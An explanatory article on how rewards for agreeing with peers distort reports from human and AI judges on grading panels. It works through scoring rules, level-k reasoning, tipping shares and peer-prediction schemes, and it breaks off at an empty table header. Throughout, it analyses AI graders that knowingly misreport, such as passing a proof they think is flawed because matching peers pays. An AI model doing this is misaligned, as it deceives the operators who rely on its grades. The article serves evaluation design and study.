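# How strategic reasoning about other judges distorts reports from AI evaluators

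## Judges, scores and levels of strategic reasoning

Developers often use language models to grade another language model's answers, a practice that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes as standard. Many use a panel of several models that grade the same answer, then combine the grades by a vote or an average. Exam boards and juries do much the same with people. A panel is useful to the extent that its members report what they found, but they may stop doing so when their reward depends on what the other members report.

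Suppose five models mark mathematical proofs as pass or fail. One of them finds a step in the middle of a proof that doesn't follow, and estimates an 80% chance that the proof is flawed. But the proof is neatly laid out and ends at the right formula, so the model estimates a 90% chance that any other grader would pass it. If the operator later has an expert check the proof and gives one point for a correct verdict, "fail" earns 0.8 points on average and "pass" earns 0.2. If the operator has no expert and instead gives the point for matching another grader picked at random, "fail" earns 0.1 and "pass" earns 0.9. A grader that maximizes its expected score will therefore fail the proof under the first rule and pass it under the second, even though its estimate of whether the proof is flawed is the same.

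A *judge* is a human or AI that grades an item, and its *peers* are the others who grade the same item. The judge's *private judgement* is what it believes about the item before it considers how others will report (here, 80% flawed). Its *report* is what it submits. *Agreement pay* is any reward that rises when a report matches a peer, the majority or the panel average.

If somebody will eventually know the true answer, there is a standard way to pay for honesty. A *proper scoring rule* is a score against the true outcome whose expected value is highest when the judge states the probability it really believes. Pennock, Syrgkanis and Vaughan, in *Bounded Rationality in Wagering Mechanisms*, give the Brier score as the common example:

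S(q, x) = 1 − (q − x)²

Here q is the reported probability that the proof is flawed, and x is 1 if it turns out flawed and 0 if it turns out sound. For a judge whose real belief is p, the expected score works out to 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The judge controls only the last term, which vanishes when q = p. With a belief of 0.8, reporting 0.8 earns 0.84 on average and reporting 0.1 earns 0.35. (This assumes the judge cares about its average score and not about the risk of a bad one.)

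But the guarantee applies to whatever x stands for. If x is a peer's verdict instead of the truth, a report of 0.1 gets the best expected score under the same formula. That report is an honest forecast of the peer's verdict, when it should be a forecast of the truth.

In game theory, a judge's *best response* is the report with the highest expected payoff, given what it believes its peers will report. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) defines an *equilibrium* as a situation in which everyone best-responds to their beliefs and those beliefs are correct. If the five graders earn points for matching, it is an equilibrium for all of them to pass the flawed proof, and also for all of them to fail it.

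### How far the guessing goes

It is a strong assumption that judges who have never met hold correct beliefs about each other. Level-k reasoning drops this assumption and supposes that each judge thinks a limited number of steps ahead. The usual example is a guessing game. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) gives the rules. A large group of players simultaneously name a number each from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to a fixed multiple of the average, such as two-thirds, wins a prize. Tied winners split the prize, and everyone else gets nothing.

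A player who gives no thought to the others might pick at random, which comes to 50 on average. A player who expects that will name two-thirds of 50, or 33. Someone who expects the others to name 33 will name 22, someone who expects 22 will name 15, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, since at any higher common number a player does better by going lower. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) uses these same levels of reasoning to rate language models.

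The levels start from a *level-0 anchor*, an unstrategic report that must come from outside the theory. A level-k judge best-responds to peers it takes to be at level k − 1, so a level-1 judge best-responds to level-0 peers. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write this as a(k) = BR(a(k − 1)), where a(k) is the action at level k and BR is the best response.

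It is a bit odd for a level-5 judge to be sure that everybody else is at exactly level 4. The *cognitive hierarchy* of Camerer and colleagues has each judge believe instead that its peers are a mixture of all the lower levels. The true share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

whose single parameter τ is the average number of steps. (Their estimate for people, over many games, is about 1.5.) A level-k judge knows the relative sizes of the groups below it, but does not realise that anyone thinks as far as it does or further. So its belief about the share of peers at a lower level h is

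g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

With τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are really at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player ignores everyone else and scales those two groups up to fill the room, which gives 40% and 60%. It then expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and names 26.7. The two models give these guesses:

| Level | Level-k: beliefs about the others | Guess | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5: beliefs about the others | Guess |
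|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 | none | 50 |
| 1 | all level 0 | 33.3 | all level 0 | 33.3 |
| 2 | all level 1 | 22.2 | 40% level 0, 60% level 1 | 26.7 |
| 3 | all level 2 | 14.8 | 28% level 0, 41% level 1, 31% level 2 | 23.9 |
| 4 | all level 3 | 9.9 | 24% level 0, 36% level 1, 27% level 2, 13% level 3 | 22.8 |

As the level rises, guesses in the level-k model approach zero, while those in the cognitive hierarchy model flatten out near 22 because deep thinkers there still account for shallow ones. Beliefs about the other players become more accurate at higher levels in the cognitive hierarchy but less accurate in plain level-k. Pennock and colleagues nevertheless prefer plain level-k for analysing mechanisms because it is easier to work with and, on the evidence they cite, predicts about as well.

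John Maynard Keynes, whose 1936 comparison of the stock market to a newspaper beauty contest inspired this literature, described investors "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". As Nagel points out, Keynes's contest has a multiple of one, so the target is the average itself. The same is true for judges rewarded for closeness to the panel average. With a multiple of one and more than two players, there are infinitely many equilibria, because any number is an equilibrium if everyone names it. A starting guess of 50 also stays at 50 at every level of reasoning, because each step multiplies it by one. If the judges share an anchor, deep strategists and judges who never considered their peers will therefore submit the same scores, and an auditor can't tell them apart from those scores alone.

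When judges are rewarded for agreement, their reports depend heavily on how level-0 judges are assumed to behave. Pennock and colleagues assume that level-0 players are honest. They note that random level-0 players would only shift the numbering by one, because honesty is the best response to random play in their betting scheme. That doesn't hold for a pass-or-fail panel that rewards matching. If a judge's peers flip coins, "pass" and "fail" earn the same on average, so a level-1 judge has no reason to prefer the honest report. If the peers pass everything out of habit, the best response at level 1 and every higher level is to pass everything too.

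The meaning of a level is also ambiguous. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, distinguish a hard limit on how far someone can reason from a belief that others don't reason very far. Both produce the same behaviour. The second interpretation will often be more natural for AI judges, since Zhang and Sarkar found that models could follow up to ten steps of this reasoning when told how deeply an opponent reasoned. Such a model may still act as a level-1 judge if it thinks its peers grade honestly, and changing what the prompt says about those peers could immediately change its reports.

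### What an AI judge stands to gain

All of this assumes that the judge wants something. Jurors on Kleros, a blockchain platform for settling disputes, want money. They stake the platform's own currency, and those who vote with the majority receive a reward, while those in the minority lose part of their stake, as Hochgürtel (2026) explains in *Guessing Is Not Judging*. In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach study a formal version in which jurors are in principle indifferent to the verdict and respond only to the payments.

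A language model can't be paid, but its operator can give it other incentives to agree with others, most simply through the prompt. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto et al. (2026) told models that they were in a meeting of 20 that would vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. Each model received a private preference for one fruit and heard that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other. When the prompt added that the vote would count in the model's performance review, five of the six models sided with their colleagues more often. GPT-5.1 had barely reacted when told that its vote would be public, but it shifted a lot once the prompt mentioned the review. The added sentence doesn't mention agreement, so the model has to infer for itself that pleasing colleagues would lead to a good review.

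Training can also reward a model for agreeing with other models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement with a panel of other models as the reward for selecting which of a model's answers to train it on, and this recovered most of the improvement gained from using known correct answers. That model was being trained to solve problems, not grade them, but an operator could train a grader the same way. Such a grader might lean toward its peers' judgments without reasoning about them while grading, because training had already reinforced agreement.

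A judge's standing on the panel can also depend on how closely it agrees with the other judges. In the decentralised network described in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026), evaluators that repeatedly diverge from the others lose influence. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a grading tool that flags statistical outliers as "rogue judges". *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) proposes choosing, for each item, the judges with the highest predicted reliability. Whether that rewards accuracy or agreement depends on what the reliability predictor was trained on.

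This kind of selection can distort a panel even if no judge on it is strategic. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a contested answer on the Thai bar exam that two human examiners scored 7 and 8 and a third scored 1. An AI judge that shared the third examiner's reading would agree less with the average of the three scores, so an operator who picks judges by agreement with that average would drop it.

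### Three reasons to move toward the peers

Suppose the grader from the opening case sees that its four peers have passed the proof, and passes it too. It may have learned something from them, it may have deferred to them without calculating anything, or it may have calculated that it would be rewarded for agreeing.

Judges are often right to learn from each other. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested nine models on problems where the correct amount of learning is known. In the medical version, a model sees a symptom that points to appendicitis with 66.7% reliability, then hears from other clinicians who are each right 66.7% of the time. If two of them say diverticulitis, one opinion cancels out the symptom and the other leaves a two-thirds chance of diverticulitis. A model that switches to diverticulitis has changed its private judgement for a good reason, and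 its report is still honest.

In the same experiment, the models seemed to defer to their peers. Under probability theory, each piece of information should get a weight of 1. In a legal version, where every source was right only 55% of the time, the models gave their peers a weight above 1.55 and their own evidence 0.81. With more reliable sources, they underweighted everything. The procedure didn't reward agreement, so this looks more like a habit of relying on others when the evidence is weak than a calculation.

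Only calculation, as in the opening case, is strategic misreporting. The judge there still thinks the proof is 80% likely to be flawed, but passes it because passing earns more.

Psychologists usually distinguish informational influence (others may know something) from normative influence (others may approve or disapprove). Deference and calculation both tend to be classed as normative, which makes the AI literature harder to interpret. The models that Bito and colleagues tested could have been working out what a reviewer would reward, or echoing how people in meetings tend to behave. A better test is to hold fixed everything the judge sees about the item and its peers, and vary only the reward. Reports that change with the reward point to calculation. This test would still miss a judge whose training has already made agreement automatic. In the literature that *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026)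 reviews, a unanimous majority reliably overrides a model's own answer. This broader finding is compatible with informational influence, deference and calculation.

Judges can also agree without shifting their reports toward one another. Kohli gave nine models the same 1,000 language-inference items. None could see the others' votes, yet all nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an equivalent of about 3.5 independent votes for its ten judges. High agreement on a panel is therefore poor evidence that any judge is being strategic.

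The remedy depends on why the reports move. If the judges share mistakes, the operator needs judges that fail in different ways, or at least some trusted examples to check the panel against. If the judges are learning from one another, the operator may not need a remedy unless it plans to count their reports as separate pieces of evidence. In that case, each judge should report before it sees the others' reports. This also addresses deference to peers whose reports are visible.

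Hiding reports does much less to stop judges from calculating what their peers will say, because a judge can predict reports it hasn't seen. Kleros already hides the votes until voting closes, and Hochgürtel objects that jurors still have to ask what the majority will decide. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a cryptographic version for AI evaluation, in which each evaluator locks in its score before anyone reveals theirs, which stops copying. The hope is that the honest score will then be the *focal point*, Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out enough for people to expect one another to choose it, but the paper concedes that this does not establish a truthful equilibrium. A shared prejudice can also be a focal point, as Hochgürtel notes, and so can a neat layout or the right formula on the last line. If the judges are calculating, the operator has to change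 what the score rewards, either by scoring reports against answers the peers cannot influence or by using *peer prediction*, a family of methods that score a report by its statistical relation to the peers' reports when there is no known right answer.

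## Calculating what a judge will report at each level of reasoning

Predicting a judge's report requires the rule that turns reports into scores, the judge's beliefs about what its peers saw, and a level-0 anchor. The calculation has four steps.

1. Write the judge's score as a function of its own report and its peers' reports.
2. Choose the anchor, with a report for each impression a judge might form of the item.
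3. Assume that all peers follow the anchor. For each impression, find the report with the highest expected score. Together these reports make up the level-1 rule.
4. Assume that all peers follow the level-1 rule, find the best reports again, and carry on upwards.

If the reporting rule at one level is the same as the rule at the level below, that rule is an equilibrium, and the calculation can stop because every higher level will produce the same rule.

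### Pay for matching one peer

*Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, describes a 2014 experiment whose numbers are convenient for this calculation. In its game, each player is a child at Halloween who gets a candy from a house of unknown type, then tells a clown which candy it was. The clown can't check, and pays each child by comparing their claim with another child's.

The same numbers fit a panel of judges. Half of all items are sound and half are flawed. A judge forms a "pass" impression of 70% of sound items and 20% of flawed ones, and judges of the same item make their mistakes independently. The operator never learns which items were sound, so it compares each judge with one randomly chosen peer and pays as follows:

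| | Peer reports "pass" | Peer reports "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reports "pass" | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| Judge reports "fail" | 0.30 | 1.20 |

A judge's own impression is evidence about its peer's impression. After a pass impression, the item is sound with probability 0.35/0.45, or 78%, so the peer also has a pass impression with probability 0.78 × 0.7 + 0.22 × 0.2, or 59%. After a fail impression, the item is sound with probability 27%, and the peer has a pass impression with probability 34%.

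Now let m be the probability, in the judge's eyes, that its peer will report "pass". Reporting "pass" earns 0.10 + 1.40m on average, and reporting "fail" earns 1.20 − 0.90m. The two are equal at m = 1.10/2.30, or 47.8%. Everything strategic about this panel comes down to which side of 47.8% the judge's belief falls on. (The grader of the neat but flawed proof, which put 90% on a peer passing it, would be far above the line.)

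If the anchor is honest, a level 1 judge expects its peer to report "pass" with probability 59% after a pass impression and 34% after a fail impression. These probabilities fall on opposite sides of the cutoff between reporting "pass" and reporting "fail". After a pass impression, the judge earns 0.92 by reporting honestly and 0.67 by lying. After a fail impression, it earns 0.90 by reporting honestly and 0.57 by lying. Level 1 is therefore honest, and so is every higher level, because each responds to an honest level below it. Average pay is about 0.91.

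Now suppose that level-0 judges flip a coin. A level-1 judge's impression is no longer informative about its peer's report, so m is 50% either way. "Pass" earns 0.80 on average and "fail" earns 0.75, so the level-1 judge passes every item, whatever it saw, even though the difference is small. A level-2 judge expects its peers to always pass, which means "pass" earns 1.50 and "fail" earns 0.30. It therefore passes every item too, as do judges at all higher levels.

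| Level-0 anchor | Level 1 | Level 2 and above | Average pay if everyone does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Honest | 0.91 |
| Coin flip | Always "pass" | Always "pass" | 1.50 |
| Always "pass" | Always "pass" | Always "pass" | 1.50 |
| Always "fail" | Always "fail" | Always "fail" | 1.20 |

Using the cognitive hierarchy instead of plain level-k doesn't fix the panel with the coin-flip anchor. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 judge believes that 40% of its peers flip coins and 60% always pass. It therefore expects a peer to report "pass" 80% of the time, so it passes everything too.

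The last column is a problem for the operator because judges earn more by ignoring the items than by grading them. Real players noticed this, and many of their groups settled on a single report regardless of the candy. But the level-k calculation doesn't use that column. A level-1 judge with a coin-flip anchor picks the report with the slightly higher expected payment, without considering how to coordinate on the best-paid outcome.

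### The tipping share

It is unlikely that all of a judge's peers are honest, or that all of them pass everything. Suppose the judge believes that a share s of them always report "pass" and the rest are honest. After a fail impression, it expects a "pass" from a random peer with probability

m = s + (1 − s) × 0.336

Setting this equal to 0.478 gives s = (0.478 − 0.336)/(1 − 0.336), or about 21%. This is the *tipping share*. If a judge believes that more than this share of its peers always give the same report, it does better by giving that report too. With five peers, one that always passes items (20%) is just too few, but two (40%) are enough. The judge will then pass an item it privately thinks is flawed, even though it believes the other three peers are honest.

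The panel can also tip toward always reporting "fail". If a share s of peers always report "fail", a judge with a pass impression expects a "pass" with probability (1 − s) × 0.589, which drops below 47.8% once s exceeds about 19%. Tipping this panel toward "fail" therefore takes slightly fewer judges who always report "fail" than tipping it toward "pass" takes judges who always report "pass", even though judges receive smaller rewards when everyone reports "fail".

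Gao and colleagues also used a symmetric table, with 1.50 for any match and 0.10 for any mismatch. Honest judges then earn 0.98 on average, and the break-even belief is 50%. Redoing the arithmetic with this table shows that about 15% of habitual failers tip the panel to "fail", but about 25% of habitual passers are needed to tip it to "pass". The payments are the same for both verdicts, so the difference comes from the items. "Pass" is the more fragile verdict because fail impressions are more common (55% of the total), and a judge with a fail impression is 66% sure that a peer shares it, against 59% for a judge with a pass impression.

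Under the symmetric payments, a level-1 judge is indifferent between its reports if the anchor is a fair coin flip. If it breaks the tie by reporting honestly, judges at all higher levels also report honestly. But if the coin lands on "pass" 51% of the time, judges at every level above the anchor pass everything. An auditor who finds a tie at level 1 should therefore treat the prediction as unknown.

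Careless peers whose errors favor neither verdict threaten a judge's honesty much less than peers with a fixed habit, such as always passing. Under the first payment table, it would take about 87% of peers flipping coins to make a judge with a fail impression report a pass, compared with 21% always passing. Under the symmetric table, no share of coin flippers would be enough.

### How much the payments can do

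Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) analysed the general two-report case in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*. In the schemes they studied, the operator takes a judge's reported impression, computes the forecast that an honest judge with that impression would make about a peer's report, and scores the forecast against the peer's actual report with a proper scoring rule. They showed that the payments affect the judge's best response only through a single break-even belief. Honesty is an equilibrium only if this break-even belief lies between the beliefs that judges hold after the two impressions.

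In the candy example, that leaves a range from 34% to 59%. The operator can move the break-even point within this range, but only better-informed judges can widen it. A break-even point near 59% protects against a share of habitual passers up to about 38%, but then almost any habitual failers will lead judges with pass impressions to report fail. A break-even point of 47% gives the best protection against both, tolerating a share of about 20% of either kind. The first of Gao and colleagues' tables already has a break-even point very close to 47%.

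The window can be much narrower. Kong and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that satisfies between 40% and 80% of its customers, with every rate in between equally likely. A satisfied diner expects another diner to be satisfied with probability 62%, and a dissatisfied diner expects it with probability 57%. Under the Brier score, a diner does equally well with either report if they believe another reviewer will report a good meal with probability 59.4%. A dissatisfied diner should therefore report a good meal if they believe that more than about 6% of reviewers are always positive, and a satisfied diner should report a bad one if they believe that more than about 4.5% are always negative. Honest reporting is an equilibrium here, but a satisfied diner scores only slightly more by being honest (0.530) than by lying (0.524).

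This is a problem for panels that grade subtle qualities such as "helpfulness". If two judges' impressions of an item are only weakly related, one judge's impression barely changes what it expects the other to report, and a small group of judges with a fixed habit can affect that expectation more. Shared blind spots make judges' impressions match more often, so honest reporting looks safer when judges are rewarded for agreeing, even though the reports are no more accurate.

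The tipping share also appears in one of the equilibria that Kong and colleagues list. In it, judges with a pass impression always pass, and those with a fail impression pass with a probability equal to the tipping share, which makes them indifferent between the two reports. This equilibrium is unstable, because if judges with a fail impression pass slightly more often, each of them does better by always passing.

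The calculations so far assume that each judge decides alone. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) considers judges who can coordinate. In one of its examples, 40 of 100 judges agree to give the same report every time. They average only 0.52 when compared with an honest peer, against 0.627 if everybody is honest, so they have to make up the loss when compared with each other. Under the first candy table, a group that agrees to pass everything comes out ahead once it makes up about 23% of each member's peers. This is slightly above the 21% at which a lone judge would join, because the lone judge takes its habitual peers as given, while the group has to beat the high scores its members would get if everyone were honest.

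### Impressions that come in degrees

In the candy example, an honest anchor kept every level honest because there were only two impressions, and the beliefs they produced were well separated. Judges usually have finer impressions. An essay can seem excellent or just about good enough, but the judge can only report "pass" or "fail".

Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, worked out what happens then. In their main example, an item's quality follows a bell curve centred on zero, and each judge sees that quality plus its own error, which has the same spread as the quality. The operator announces a standard, such as "pass anything that looks better than 0.1", and awards one point for matching a peer.

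A judge whose impression of an item is 0.11 should fail it, even though 0.11 is above the line of 0.1. On average, half of that impression is error, so the best guess for a peer's impression is 0.055, and the peer will probably fail the item. The scheme would look safe if impressions came only as "above 0.1" and "below 0.1", because a peer's impression would then probably be on the same side of the line as the judge's, with probability 64% for a judge above it and 69% for a judge below it.

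The level-k calculation follows directly. If peers pass everything above a threshold t, a judge with impression x expects a peer's impression to be x/2, and it is indifferent when x/2 = t. Its own best threshold is 2t. The threshold doubles at every level:

| Level | Passes impressions above | Share of items passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (announced standard) | 0.1 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 39% |
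| 3 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1% |

The anchor is honest, a level 1 judge is almost honest, and a level 5 judge fails nearly everything. A threshold that started slightly below zero would instead fall with each level until everything passed. Only a threshold of exactly zero stays the same at every level. An operator who asks for a high bar and rewards judges for agreeing with each other could end up with judges who fail nearly everything.

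Frongillo and colleagues describe the drift as gradual, with a few judges at a time adjusting to how the others have been reporting. The drift ends in the same place, but more reliable judges slow it down, because the threshold grows by a factor of 1/ρ per level, where ρ is the correlation between two judges' impressions. At a correlation of 0.5 the threshold doubles with each level. At 0.9 it grows by 11%, which would hardly matter for a panel that reasons only one or two steps ahead.

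Deeper reasoning does harm in this case, so the result for two impressions is falsely reassuring. Before relying on that result, an auditor would want to know how many items fall close to the pass mark.

### A graded score for accuracy and closeness

Numerical grades allow a compromise. The operator might have the true score for each item, at least eventually, but also want judges to be consistent with one another. So it penalises both kinds of error:

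score = −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − ā)²

Here a is the judge's report, θ is the true quality, ā is the panel average, and r is the weight on closeness to that average. The best report is a weighted average of two expectations:

a = (1 − r) E[θ] + r E[ā]

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002), which models how investors use news, has the same best response. Its closeness term differs slightly because it compares each person's distance from the others with the average such distance, so one person's gain is another's loss. This doesn't change the best response, because nobody in a very large group can shift the group's average.

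Suppose each judge has two equally precise cues about an essay's quality. The private cue, x, comes from the judge's own careful reading. The shared cue, y, is something the whole panel sees, such as an automatic pre-score. The judge's best estimate of the quality is then the midpoint, (x + y)/2. An honest judge reports this estimate, which gives its private cue a weight of 0.50.

What should it expect from the panel? If its peers put weight w on their own readings, their private errors cancel out in a large panel, and the average is wθ + (1 − w)y. The judge doesn't know θ, so it substitutes its estimate (x + y)/2. Its own reading therefore enters its forecast of the panel with weight w/2. Adding the two parts of the score gives

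w(next) = (1 − r)/2 + r w/2

At r = 0.5, an honest anchor gives the values 0.50, 0.375, 0.344 and 0.336, which continue to fall toward one third. The general limit is (1 − r)/(2 − r), which matches Morris and Shin's equilibrium when the cues are equally precise.

| Weight on closeness, r | Level 0 (honest) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
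| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.344 | 0.336 | 0.333 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0 |

For example, take r = 0.5 and a judge whose own reading suggests 60 when the pre-score is 80. An honest report would be 70. The judge reports 72.5 at level 1, about 73.1 at level 2, and 73.3 with unlimited reasoning, so the first level accounts for three quarters of the total distortion.

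Cornand and Heinemann (2013), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, give nearly the same table, but number the levels one higher, so their "level 1" is the honest report. Their level-0 players pick at random from all real numbers, which gives no guidance about the average, so the best response is to aim for the truth. In their experiment with r = 0.5, people put an average weight of 0.44 on the private cue. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, have level-0 players choose at random between the two cues. Those choices average out to the midpoint, so level 1 is the same whether level-0 players are random or honest. Comparing estimates of depth across papers requires checking how each paper numbers its levels.

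A shift of three points does more damage to the panel's average than to any single report. Private errors cancel when the operator averages many reports, but the error in the pre-score doesn't, because every judge saw it. Honest judges pass on half of that error to the average, and fully strategic ones at r = 0.5 pass on two thirds. The operator's consistency bonus therefore makes the average less reliable, even though the reports look more reliable. The squared error of a single report rises by 11%, while that of a large panel's average rises by 78%.

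Morris and Shin's best-known result is that a more precise shared cue can move individual reports further from the truth, because people rely on it too heavily. With equilibrium play, this can happen only if r is above one half and the private cue is at least eight times as precise as the shared one. Cornand and Heinemann found that a more precise shared cue always helps at level 1, as numbered here, and can do harm only from level 2 up. Showing the panel a decent shared cue is probably worthwhile for an operator who reads individual scores, but the case is weaker for one who relies on the panel average.

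### Why depth alone predicts little

Under the graded score, deeper strategic reasoning can bring a judge's report closer to the honest one, so the panels whose judges reason most deeply are not always the most distorted. Suppose that unstrategic judges copy the pre-score, so the anchor puts a weight of 0 on the private cue. At r = 0.5, level 1 gives the private cue a weight of 0.25, level 2 gives 0.31 and level 3 gives 0.33. Each level brings the weight closer to the honest 0.50, but it never exceeds one third.

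If the anchor ignores the pre-score, a level 1 judge puts a weight of exactly 0.50 on the private cue, which matches honest reporting only by coincidence. At level 2, the weight drops to 0.375.

As long as r is below 1, the anchor's effect on the graded score fades as judges reason more deeply, because each level multiplies the score's distance from its limit by r/2. When judges are rewarded for matching a verdict, the anchor still determines which outcome they move towards, however deeply they reason. With the two impressions of the candy example, they reach that outcome at level 1 and further reasoning changes nothing. With finer impressions, they move closer to it at every level, as the doubling threshold did. A rough guess about the anchor is therefore enough for auditing a graded panel whose judges reason deeply, but not for auditing a pass-or-fail panel at any depth of reasoning. Finding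 out what anchors AI judges actually have requires measurement.

Under some payment rules, a judge's report never settles as the level of reasoning rises. In another of Gao and colleagues' payment tables, a judge's pay depends on three peers and is highest when it agrees with two of them but not all three. If all three report "pass", the judge earns 0.80 for "pass" and 0.90 for "fail". If all three report "fail", these payments are reversed. Starting from an anchor that always reports "pass", a level 1 judge always reports "fail", a level 2 judge always reports "pass", and the reports keep alternating at higher levels. If the anchor is honest, judges at every level report honestly under the same table.

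A judge's report also depends on what it believes its peers can see. Shapiro and colleagues consider a naive judge that assumes everyone else's private cue is identical to its own. Under the score above, this judge expects honest peers to report the same thing it would, so it has no reason to adjust its report at any level of reasoning. The distortion comes entirely from knowing that peers saw something different. Copies of one model reading the same prompt might reasonably make the naive assumption. Their reports would then be honest, but the copies would still share most of their errors.

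These patterns limit how well an auditor can infer a judge's depth of reasoning from its reports. Zhang and Sarkar point out that behaviour reveals depth only if every level leads to a different action. A panel that passes everything could be at level 1 or level 50. In the graded example, the reports do differ by level, but those at levels 2 and 3 are less than 0.2 points apart on a 100-point scale, a difference that ordinary noise would hide.

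### Three grades of robustness

The operator can use the same calculation to compare scoring designs. For each design, the operator checks how wide a range of peers would leave honest reporting as the best response, instead of fixing one anchor.

The most demanding standard is *dominant truthfulness*, which means that honesty is a best response whatever the peers do. A proper score against an expert's verdict meets this standard because peers' reports don't affect the score. The standard can also be met when they do. In the betting scheme that Pennock and colleagues studied, each judge's payoff is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If everyone has to report, the subtraction changes a judge's payoff but not which report is best. The result is weaker if judges can sit out. Reports then stay honest at each level provided that, at the levels below, the decision to take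 part doesn't depend on what a judge saw. Even then, participation falls as reasoning deepens, because judges who expect only well-informed opponents stay away. Some designs aim for dominant truthfulness without known answers by comparing reports across several items, though Frongillo and colleagues show that finer impressions cause problems there too.

A more modest standard is honesty against the peers a judge plausibly faces, which the tipping share measures. If an operator is confident that judges expect no more than one peer in ten to pass everything by habit, a tipping share of 21% leaves a margin, and one of 6% is too low. Judges act on what they believe about their peers, so a rumour about lenient peers can do as much damage as lenient peers. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, use a related measure for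 populations that learn over time. In their model, strategies that earn higher rewards spread, and they measure how large a set of starting mixtures leads to an honest population. In the simplest case, where judges are either honest or always pass, the boundary of that set is the tipping share. If the tipping share is 21%, always passing spreads when more than 21% of judges start out doing it and dies out when fewer do.

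The weakest standard is that honesty should be a judge's best strategy if all the other judges are honest. Gao and colleagues' payment tables guarantee this, and it is usually what a designer means by a "truthful equilibrium". It is worth having, but a scheme can meet it and still fail in the ways described above, such as the coin-flip anchor that leads to passing every item or the restaurant where 6% of reviewers can silence the rest. An operator who reads that a scheme is truthful should find out which of these standards the proof meets.

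The mixed graded score doesn't meet even the weakest requirement, because a judge at r = 0.5 who knows every peer is honest still does best by cutting the weight on its own reading from 0.50 to 0.375.

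## Estimating how deeply human judges reason about others

To predict a panel's reports, an operator needs to know how many steps its members take when reasoning about each other. Most of the evidence on people comes from games in which each level of reasoning leads to a different choice, so an experimenter can infer the level from the choice. Because these games have no honest answer, they show how far people reason about each other but not how many would simply report what they saw.

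### What the experiments found

Nagel ran the guessing game with 166 people in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13 a round. Depending on the group, the target was half, two-thirds or four-thirds of the average. Nagel started at 50, multiplied by the group's fraction for each step of reasoning, and matched a choice to a step if it fell close enough to the result. In the two-thirds groups, 30 to 37 counted as one step and 20 to 25 as two. In groups where the target was below the average, almost half of the first choices fell near one or two steps. Only 6–10% of people went to three steps or further. Reasoning that far wouldn't have helped in the two-thirds groups, where the best number was about 25.

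Each group played four rounds and saw the average after each one. Guesses fell quickly (in one group the median went from 33 to 10), but most people kept reasoning about the same number of steps from a lower starting point. When Nagel measured steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common choice in every round. Judges who see last week's panel average could likewise change their reports without reasoning more deeply.

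Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of steps in their Poisson model, from 24 sets of guessing-game data. The mean estimate was 1.6 and the median 1.3. Estimates were near 0 for community-college students, 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In one comparison, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 at least doubled τ, though only 14 people played for the higher amount. Camerer and colleagues also made 60 estimates from other kinds of games. Their median was 1.55, and the middle half fell between 0.98 and 2.21, so 1.5 is a reasonable default.

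A single guess is weak evidence of how someone thinks. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had each person play 16 games with varied parameters, so that different decision rules predicted clearly different patterns of choices. They also recorded which information people looked up. They concluded that most people understood the games and tried to maximise their pay, but had oversimplified ideas of what others would do. Level-k reasoning explained well the predictable part of people's departures from equilibrium. Many more people were classified at levels 1 and 2 than at level 3, according to *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017).

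Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, instead designed a single game that gives players little reason to think in other ways. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 is the natural starting point, the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on.

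Of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19, and most of these explained their choice as one, two or three steps of reasoning. Another 20% asked for 16 or less. Students in this second group often said they had guessed, and only one described four steps. Arad and Rubinstein also tried two other versions, one with a more attractive starting point and one that made extra steps free, but people reasoned no further in either.

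| Estimate | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4+ |
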